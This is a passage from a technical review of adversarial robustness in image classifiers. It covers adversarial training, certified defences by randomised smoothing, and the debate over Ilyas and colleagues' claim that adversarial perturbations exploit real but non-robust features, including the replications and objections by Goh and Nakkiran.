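The comparison with a similar design is fairer but only approximate. For 94 of the networks, *VanillaBench* had no published accuracy for the same design, so it used that of a related design. Restricting the comparison to exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points but hardly changes the others. The robust networks were also often trained on millions of synthetic images not used to train the standard networks, so the gaps may understate how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust.

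The best robust CIFAR-10 networks lose less accuracy on ordinary images than the average ones. The record-holder's 93.7% is about 6 points below the best standard network but only about 1 point below the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench's list. Combining a robust network with a standard one can recover some of the loss. One such pair on the leaderboard reaches 95.2% on ordinary images and 69.7% under attack. Whether some loss is unavoidable is a theoretical question, and it is part of the debate over robust and non-robust features.

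Adversarial training also needs far more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Their record-holding model, which also trained on many synthetic images, used more than $10^{21}$ operations to learn to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. By their rule of thumb, training Llama-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, took only about 40 times as many.

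### Guarantees from random noise

A better attack could lower any of these robust accuracies. A certified defence avoids this by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. Randomised smoothing, a method from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), can do this for a network of any design.

To classify an image, the method makes many copies, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on all of them. The final answer is the most common label. If that label has probability $p_A$ on a noisy copy and the next most common has probability $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

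$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the bell-curve function from Gilmer and colleagues' limit. The guarantee works because a perturbation only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If that shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the leading label cannot lose many votes. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the attacker moves the cloud straight towards a flat decision boundary.

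If σ is 0.25 and the two most common labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed radius $R$ is about 0.32. It rises to 0.58 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the method labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large.

The probabilities are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above about 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.8σ.

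The L∞ budgets on the leaderboards are hard to cover in this way. An L2 guarantee needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every change within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. Even with σ at 0.5, half the range from black to white, the leading label would have to win on all but about 1 in 4,000 noisy copies to reach that radius. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image and a budget of 4/255, the radius would have to be about 6.1.

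One network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has been proven, by a method other than AutoAttack, to classify at least 32.2% of test images correctly under any L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so its exact robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But it classifies only 44.7% of ordinary images correctly. Proofs can also contain mistakes. According to Talluri, a benchmark called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

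### Other kinds of change

A network's robustness score for one norm is weak evidence of its robustness under others. Training against L∞ perturbations, for example, does not include the large change to a single pixel value that an L2 budget allows. Talluri describes a larger test, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues attacked 16 networks in nine ways, at 20 strengths each. Against the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even where their average scores had improved.

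Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 networks with the Auto-ART software and found that their robustness to the worst kind of perturbation was 23.5 points lower than their average over several kinds. This is weaker evidence, since it comes from one researcher's test of a new tool.

Adversarial training can lower a network's accuracy on some image changes that involve no attacker, although it raises average accuracy across a collection of noise, blur, weather and other damage. Croce and colleagues give an example from that collection, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained for L∞ robustness classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

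## Do adversarial perturbations carry real features of the data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations work by altering patterns that actually predict the label. In their view, photographs contain many faint patterns that are typical of one class but that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and a small perturbation can reverse them. On this account, a network that mislabels an adversarial example is responding to real evidence for the wrong class.

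The idea grew out of an artificial task that some of the same researchers had published a year earlier.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong value, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

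The second part means that each weak value comes from a bell curve with a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong value gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak value matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak values has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Zero is three standard deviations from that mean, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak values.

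Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak value by 0.06 against the label moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The same shift moves the strong value only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

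No classifier can combine the two advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%.

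The number 19 comes from the attack making two kinds of input indistinguishable. An attacked input from class +1 with a correct strong value looks exactly like an unaltered input from class −1 with a wrong strong value, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. Only 5% of unaltered inputs have a wrong strong value, while 95% of attacked inputs look like them, which is 19 times as many. Each point of ordinary accuracy that a classifier gains by relying on the weak values therefore lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points.

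The weak values add up like the small pushes in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, but here we also know why training leaves ordinary inputs so easy to push across the boundary. The model learns to rely on the weak values because they are the best evidence available.

Unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' model, more data would not help either, because even a classifier that knows the distribution exactly has to use the weak values to get the highest ordinary accuracy. A different training objective does help. For slightly stronger weak values, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained for accuracy gets more than 99% of unaltered inputs right and less than 1% of attacked ones. If the same classifier minimises the adversarial loss instead, it gets 95% of both kinds of input right.

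The conflict follows from the assumption that the strong value is sometimes wrong. If $p$ were 1, a classifier could be perfect on both measures. People seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, which is a reason to doubt that real images resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks score higher than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that networks might rely on these patterns even when a perfect robust classifier exists.

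Their experiments on real images give the model some support. When they trained networks on only a few MNIST images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy. The benefit shrank as they added images, and with the full training set adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy. In linear MNIST classifiers, standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. A classifier trained in the standard way on only the better-correlated pixels was fairly robust, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. The researchers acknowledge that some of the weight on weaker pixels may come from noise, because the number of training images is limited.

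### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the distinction between strong and weak values into general definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, such as the brightness of one pixel or a measure of how furry the object looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and they state the definitions for two classes, +1 and −1.

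A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

This means the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. After the scaling, the left-hand side is the correlation between the feature and the label.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

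Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to $x$, and "inf" selects the one that most weakens the feature's agreement with the correct label. A robust feature still agrees with that label, on average, when every image is perturbed in this way.

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second, even with γ equal to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

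A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong one. The task with 10,000 weak values contains both robust and non-robust features.

| Feature | Correlation with the label | After the worst change of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong value | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak value | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak values | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Whether a feature is robust depends on how much the attacker can change each value. If that limit were 1, the strong value would also be non-robust, because its correlation would fall to −0.10.

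In this framework a classifier is a weighted sum of features, and its answer is the sign of the sum:

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

$F$ is the set of features the classifier has learned, $w_f$ is the weight of each, and $b$ is a constant. Standard training rewards a feature only for its correlation with the label. Ilyas and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well. Adversarial training uses a loss that rises when an attacker can reverse a feature, which discourages the use of non-robust features.

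The definitions of useful, non-robust features cover more than intended. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that they also include a combination of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one, and Ilyas and colleagues accept this.

### Removing non-robust features from a training set

The definitions don't show that photographs contain useful, non-robust features. If photographs do contain them, and if these features make networks vulnerable, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter out the non-robust ones.

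They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5. For an image $x$, let $g(x)$ be the list of activations in this network's last layer before the class scores. These activations are the features that the network uses to choose a label. For every training image $x$ with label $y$, they picked another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its class. They then changed the pixels of $x_0$ by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, until the robust network's activations were close to those for $x$:

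$$x_r = \arg\min_{z \in [0,1]^m} \|g(z) - g(x)\|_2, \qquad \text{starting from } z = x_0$$

The result, $x_r$, went into a new training set with the label $y$.

The random starting image matters because the search adjusts only the features that the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues assume that the other features stay roughly as they were in $x_0$. Since the class of $x_0$ is unrelated to $y$, those features no longer help predict the label.

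They then trained a new network on this "robustified" set with standard training and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
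| Standard, on the robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images produced a network that resisted nearly half of the attacks at the smaller budget. The control images were made by the same process, with only a different network guiding the search, so they show that not just any images made this way would have the same effect. The control images mostly resemble their random starting images, so they look mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

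Many defences have failed against better attacks, so the 48.2% accuracy needs checking. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, tried a second loss, and searched over step sizes, but none of these lowered the accuracy by more than 2 points. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the new images do not simply encode the weights of the network that guided the search.

The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.25, it correctly classified 77.3% of its own training images, 62.5% of new images made by the same filter, and 48.3% of ordinary test images. About half of the drop from 77.3% to 48.3% comes from overfitting, and the rest arises because the filtered images differ from ordinary ones.

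The new network had the same kind of architecture and the same training algorithm as networks with no robustness at all, and only the training images had changed. An explanation of adversarial examples that mentions only the design of networks, or only the way people train them, must therefore be incomplete. The experiment doesn't reduce the computation needed to make a robust network, because someone has to train a robust network first to make the images.

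### Learning from mislabelled images

The second experiment tests whether the perturbations contain patterns that predict a class. If they do, a network should be able to learn to recognise that class from the perturbations alone.

Ilyas and colleagues began with a standard network $C$. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, they chose a target class $t$ and used PGD to find a small perturbation that makes $C$ label the image $t$:

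$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

For CIFAR-10, they altered each image in 100 steps, staying within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original. They then added the altered image to a new training set with the label $t$ instead of $y$. For example, they might change a picture of a dog almost invisibly towards "cat" and label it "cat". To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

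They made two versions. In D_rand, the target is random, so pictures of dogs carry all ten labels equally often. In D_det, each image gets the label of the class that follows its original class in numerical order, with the last class going back to the first. In the usual CIFAR-10 order, every dog is labeled "frog" and every truck is labeled "airplane".

Finally, they trained new networks from scratch on these sets, using standard training, and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad categories such as dogs, birds and insects. For those larger images, they used an L2 budget of 3.

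| Test photographs | Accuracy after training on the original set | After training on D_rand | After training on D_det |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The networks were never trained on a correctly labelled set of frogs, yet they recognised frogs, and most of what they had learned about the class came from perturbations that a person can hardly see.

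The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in that dataset. If each class contributes the same number of test images, a network could score about 58% by always answering "dog". But neither training set favors that answer, since all labels are equally common in D_rand and every picture of a dog in D_det has some other label.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected to check whether results on the original test set hold up. The networks trained on D_rand scored 55% and those trained on D_det scored 44%, so the effect isn't limited to the original test images.

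Other researchers have reproduced these experiments, and none of the replication attempts failed. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments on the work for the online journal *Distill*. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical and rebuilt the experiments independently. Goh reproduced both mislabelled sets with L2 perturbations, and Nakkiran reproduced D_det with L2 and L∞ perturbations. Nakkiran found that the effect was easy to obtain and persisted through many changes to the set-up.

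### What the fixed labels rule out

D_det gave lower accuracy than D_rand but is the better evidence, because the perturbations in D_rand can also carry a faint trace of robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team's reply to the comments, using a single feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot reverse it, but the attacker can still shift it slightly.

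In D_rand, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, with a feature value of 1.1 after the nudge, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9, so their average is 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. The feature now correlates slightly with the assigned label, in the correct direction, and a network could learn from it to tell real cats from real dogs. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of the accuracy from D_rand comes from this leakage.

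With only these two classes, every image labelled "cat" in D_det shows a dog and has a feature value of −0.9, while every image labelled "dog" shows a cat and has a value of 0.9. The feature predicts the assigned labels very well, but the relationship is the reverse of the true one, so a network that learns it will classify real cats as dogs. The perturbation does not prevent this, because by definition it is too small to reverse a robust feature.

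A network trained on D_det can therefore learn from the visible content of the pictures or from the perturbations. If it learns from the visible content, it will call real dogs "frog" and score close to zero on the test set. If it learns from the perturbations, its score depends on whether their patterns also occur in ordinary photographs.

A network trained on D_det scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, much higher than it would have if perturbations only exploited bugs. Engstrom and colleagues describe such a bug: a network puts a large weight on a quantity that happens to fit the training data but doesn't predict the class of new photographs. An attacker can change the network's answer by making this quantity slightly positive or negative. A second network trained on the resulting images would learn the same quantity, because it matches the assigned labels, but would do no better than chance on real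 photographs. On CIFAR-10 that is about 10%, and a network that learned from the pictures instead of the perturbations would score lower.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the network relies on the visible content. They tested the network again with shifted labels, where the correct answer for a dog is "frog". They then repeated the whole experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network.

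| Network used to compute the perturbations | Agreement with the correct labels | Agreement with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the second row, the new network learned only from robust features. Small perturbations seldom change an adversarially trained network's answer, so perturbations made using one add little evidence for the new class to the pictures. The new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels and did worse than chance on the correct ones. In the first row, the network relied mainly on the perturbations. Although the visible content of every picture was a reliable guide to the assigned label, the network's answers matched the correct labels almost three times as often as the shifted ones.

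When Ilyas and colleagues made D_rand with the adversarially trained network, accuracy on the correct labels was 25.2%. This is above chance, probably because of leakage, which is another reason to give more weight to D_det.

The result does not show that a network needs only non-robust features, since 43.7% is less than half the accuracy reached by training with the original labels. But the score may understate how much non-robust features can do, because the robust features in D_det lead the network away from the correct answer.

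### Transfer as shared features

The experiment with the mislabelled sets tested whether the direction that fools separately trained networks also helps to predict the label, which Goodfellow and colleagues had not done. The result also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so two networks trained on different samples from it will tend to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those features for one network also reverses them for the other.

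Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed this in their artificial task. Every classifier trained for accuracy relies on the 10,000 weak values, whichever sample it learned from, so shifting all of those values against the label fools every classifier. Perturbations in Schmidt and colleagues' model don't transfer this way, because they exploit noise in a single sample. The features account can therefore better explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

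Ilyas and colleagues predicted that if transfer comes from shared features, the network designs that best learn the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should also be the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. They tested this on five designs: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. To measure how well each design learns those features, they trained it on a D_det set made with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50, then measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each design on the original data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

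The same pattern appeared when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. Nakkiran had suggested this stricter test, whose results are harder to explain by general fragility.

The comparison covered only five designs, and one had an advantage in both tests because it was the same design as the network that supplied the perturbations. Some designs might also resemble a ResNet-50 in ways unrelated to features of the data. However, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. When Engstrom and colleagues added this case to the graph of the five designs, it fell on the same trend line.

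### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues supplemented the experiments with a mathematical model in which they could calculate exactly where the vulnerability comes from. Again there are two classes. The inputs in each form a Gaussian cloud, one centred on $\mu$ and the other on $-\mu$. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far they spread in each direction. The classifier learns $\mu$ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then labels a new input by the sign of

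$$x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. In effect, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), whereas the attacker's budget is set in pixel values, using the L2 norm.

A case with two directions shows why this matters. In the first direction, the class centres are at +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. In the second, they are at +0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Each direction alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, because each centre is two standard deviations from zero. The classifier's weights are the centre divided by the variance:

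$$w_1 = \frac{1}{0.25} = 4 \qquad\qquad w_2 = \frac{0.1}{0.0025} = 40$$

A classifier that uses both directions is 99.8% accurate. But an attacker can move an input from the centre of its class to the decision boundary with a perturbation of length 0.2, almost all of it in the second direction. That length is four standard deviations in the second direction and less than half a standard deviation in the first. If the classifier used only the first direction, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 1.

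The second direction is a useful, non-robust feature. The classifier is optimal for the true distribution, so its vulnerability comes entirely from the difference between the two measures of distance.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for an attacker who has no fixed budget but pays a penalty for longer perturbations. Let $C$ be the strength of the penalty and $d$ the number of dimensions. The attack then raises the loss, apart from a constant factor, by

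$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and "tr" is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the formula's value is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, so that the two measures of distance agree. With $C = 2$ and two directions that each have a variance of 1, the value is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, the total variance is the same but the value is about 36.

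A second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this model. The classifier still learns the true centres, but it replaces the true covariance Σ with a larger one:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

The number λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. In the example with two directions, λ is about 200 for an attacker whose perturbations have a typical length of 0.05. The classifier then treats the variance in the second direction as 0.01, four times its true value, while the variance in the first hardly changes, from 0.25 to 0.26. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weight on the second direction, which carries valid evidence that is easy to change, from 40 to about 10, while the weight on the first falls only from 4 to about 3.8. Reaching the boundary from the centre of a class now takes a perturbation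 of length 0.45 instead of 0.2, and ordinary accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.3%.

Adversarial training also rotates the classifier's boundary. The angle between the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest and the line joining the two class centres falls from 79° to 63°. Ilyas and colleagues prove that such an improvement holds in the worst case over all positions of the centres. They offer this as a reason why, as Tsipras and colleagues observed, the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like the objects in the pictures.

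This is the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described. They attributed the strongest tilt to overfitting, but in the Gaussian model the tilt maximizes ordinary accuracy, and a classifier trained on unlimited data would still have it.

The theorems are limited because real photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds, and because the attacker in the model tries to make an input look untypical of its own class, which isn't quite the same as trying to change its label. The model also doesn't settle whether a robust classifier must always be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues give another example, with two features, in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds this classifier, but standard training doesn't, because the non-robust feature also helps to lower the loss.

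### What the researchers claim

The paper's introduction calls adversarial vulnerability a "direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, and its title makes an even stronger claim. In their reply to the comments, Engstrom and colleagues claim more narrowly that adversarial vulnerability can arise when a perturbation reverses features that are useful for classifying ordinary inputs, and that the perturbations standard attacks find do reverse such features. The experiments support this narrower claim. They show that the perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not that these patterns account for every error.

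If adversarial examples were only bugs, better training methods might remove them as a side effect, for instance by reducing overfitting. But if non-robust features are useful, training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them, even if its other flaws are fixed. Its designers would have to discourage their use directly, as adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues also use this idea to explain why robust training needs more data, since a network that does not use non-robust features gets less information from each image. They expect random noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, which would help explain why methods such as randomised smoothing work.

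Engstrom and colleagues reject the claim, which readers had attributed to them, that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accept that overfitting to a limited sample and the geometry of high-dimensional space can also produce adversarial examples, and that Nakkiran had built some that correspond to no useful feature. But they argue that removing every bug would still leave the examples that come from features.

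The results do not prove that the dataset alone causes adversarial examples. A dataset may contain useful, non-robust features that a given network never learns, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that lead to adversarial examples. The robustified images show that changing the data can be enough to make a network more robust, but they don't rule out that changing the network could also be enough.

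## What do the objections to the features account establish?

A network trained on D_det, where every label is wrong, still labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Several critics have reproduced the effect, so the argument is about what the perturbations contain. Three of the six comments that *Distill* published in August 2019 interpreted the experiments with mislabelled images differently, and later papers have added further interpretations.

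### Traces of robust features

In D_rand, a perturbation can move a robust feature slightly towards the assigned label, and a network might learn from that change. Goh measured how much it could learn this way. He took ten features, one per class, from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far a perturbation of a given length can move it, and prove that it is robust to L2 changes of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on each mislabelled set, using only those ten values per image, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

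The classifier scored 23.5% after training on D_rand and 6.81% after training on D_det, compared with 10% for guessing. The robust features in D_rand therefore help a little, while those in D_det lead the classifier away from the correct answer, as Ilyas and colleagues intended.

Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the 88% seems to come from the wrong dataset. Training on D_rand gave 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset he used, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. His total for D_det, "out of 44%", does match the CIFAR-10 result. With the correct total for D_rand, leakage could explain about a quarter of the accuracy above chance (13.5 of 53.3 points), rather than about a sixth.

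Even that is a lower limit, because non-linear robust features might reveal more. But the test measures what a classifier can learn from robust features alone, and a network that sees the whole image may rely on other patterns. The objection is a good reason to discount D_rand, but it does not undermine D_det, and Goh himself finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy on D_det.

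### A definition that admits too much

Goh's other comment looked for useful, non-robust features in a simple case, telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 with linear features. If a feature has weights $a$, and the weighted sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$ over the data, then its correlation with the label after the worst L2 perturbation of length ε is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

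The second term is large when the images vary little in the direction of $a$. Goh computed both terms for the main directions in which the images vary. The fragile directions were also less useful, and none was both fragile and highly predictive.

He could build such a feature by adding up many weak, fragile directions, like the 10,000 weak values in Tsipras and colleagues' task, or by mixing a robust, predictive direction with a fragile, useless one. For the second method, suppose $R$ and $U$ each have a variance of 1. $R$ is robust and has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while $U$ is fragile and unrelated to either the label or $R$. The mixture $(R+U)/\sqrt{2}$ has a correlation of 0.57 with the label. If a small perturbation can move $U$ by 2 against the label, the correlation falls to −0.85. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its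 only predictive part, $R$, is robust.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that D_det rules out this explanation of their results. An attack on the mixture would change only $U$. The predictive part, $R$, would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the altered images would learn to associate $R$ with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs.

Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has non-robust features and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on the data. Tanay and Griffin's classifier, which gets the sign of every rational number wrong, shows how this can happen. It predicts the sign of a random number perfectly, yet an arbitrarily small change to the number can reverse its answer, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. The numbers don't cause this fragility, since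 the plain sign function predicts just as well and a small change can reverse its answer only near zero.

The charge is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does not undermine the experiment. D_det tests whether, from perturbations computed on one trained network, another network can learn something that holds for new photographs, and an artificial twin of this kind would fail that test. The objection does weaken the features account, because "non-robust features exist in the data" has no precise meaning apart from such experiments. Goh called finding a definition that separates the cases an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed.

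### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main objection is an experiment. When PGD alters a dog so that a network sees a plane, it probably makes the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without such hints. He trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and searched for changes that fool the target network $f$ but none of the ten. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a wrong target label $t$, the search minimises

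$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term falls as $f$ moves towards the wrong label, and the second falls as the other ten networks' confidence in the correct label rises.

He then checked whether these perturbations fool a newly trained network and used them to build his own versions of D_det. The table's last two columns give results for networks trained from scratch on those sets. The shifted labels are the ones that match the visible content of the training pictures.

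| Perturbation | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned almost nothing about the correct labels from the non-transferring perturbations. They learned from the visible content instead, and so did worse than chance on ordinary photographs. Such perturbations exist for nearly every image, so Nakkiran concluded that bugs are abundant and that PGD happens to find features.

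Besides keeping out patterns of the wrong class, the second term in Nakkiran's search may reward strengthening patterns of the correct class, which would help a new network learn the shifted labels. Random target labels avoid this problem, because then neither the picture nor any pattern of its original class predicts the label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, also ran that version. The resulting network scored 11.3%, barely above chance, which supports Nakkiran's reading.

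Engstrom and colleagues, who accept that bugs and features coexist, replied that Nakkiran's result strengthens their proposed link between features and transfer. Other networks were not fooled by his perturbations and also learned nothing from training on them. The features account predicts this result, unlike an account that treats transfer as unrelated to the data.

Another part of their reply is weaker. They argued that if PGD added only a trace of non-robust features, a network trained on D_det would still learn mainly from the visible content. In their own experiment it didn't. But in Nakkiran's L∞ version, the network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones (40.4% to 23.7%), and in his L2 version they matched the correct labels only slightly more often. A network can learn from the perturbations in all these set-ups, but whether it relies on them more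 than on the visible content depends on the details.

Nakkiran also showed that the original result implies an attacker could severely reduce a network's accuracy by altering its training images but none of the labels. If each label in D_det is moved back one class, every picture has its correct label, and only the nearly invisible perturbation points to the next class. A network trained on this set should give ordinary photographs the label one class before the correct one 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Nakkiran derived this from the symmetry of the labels and did not run it as a separate experiment.

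### Black squares and white squares

Perturbations without features might still depend indirectly on fragile patterns in photographs. To rule this out, Nakkiran built a dataset without such patterns. Every picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong.

The task has an easy robust solution. A white picture has no value below 0.9, so a classifier that checks whether the average is positive will resist any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test picture.

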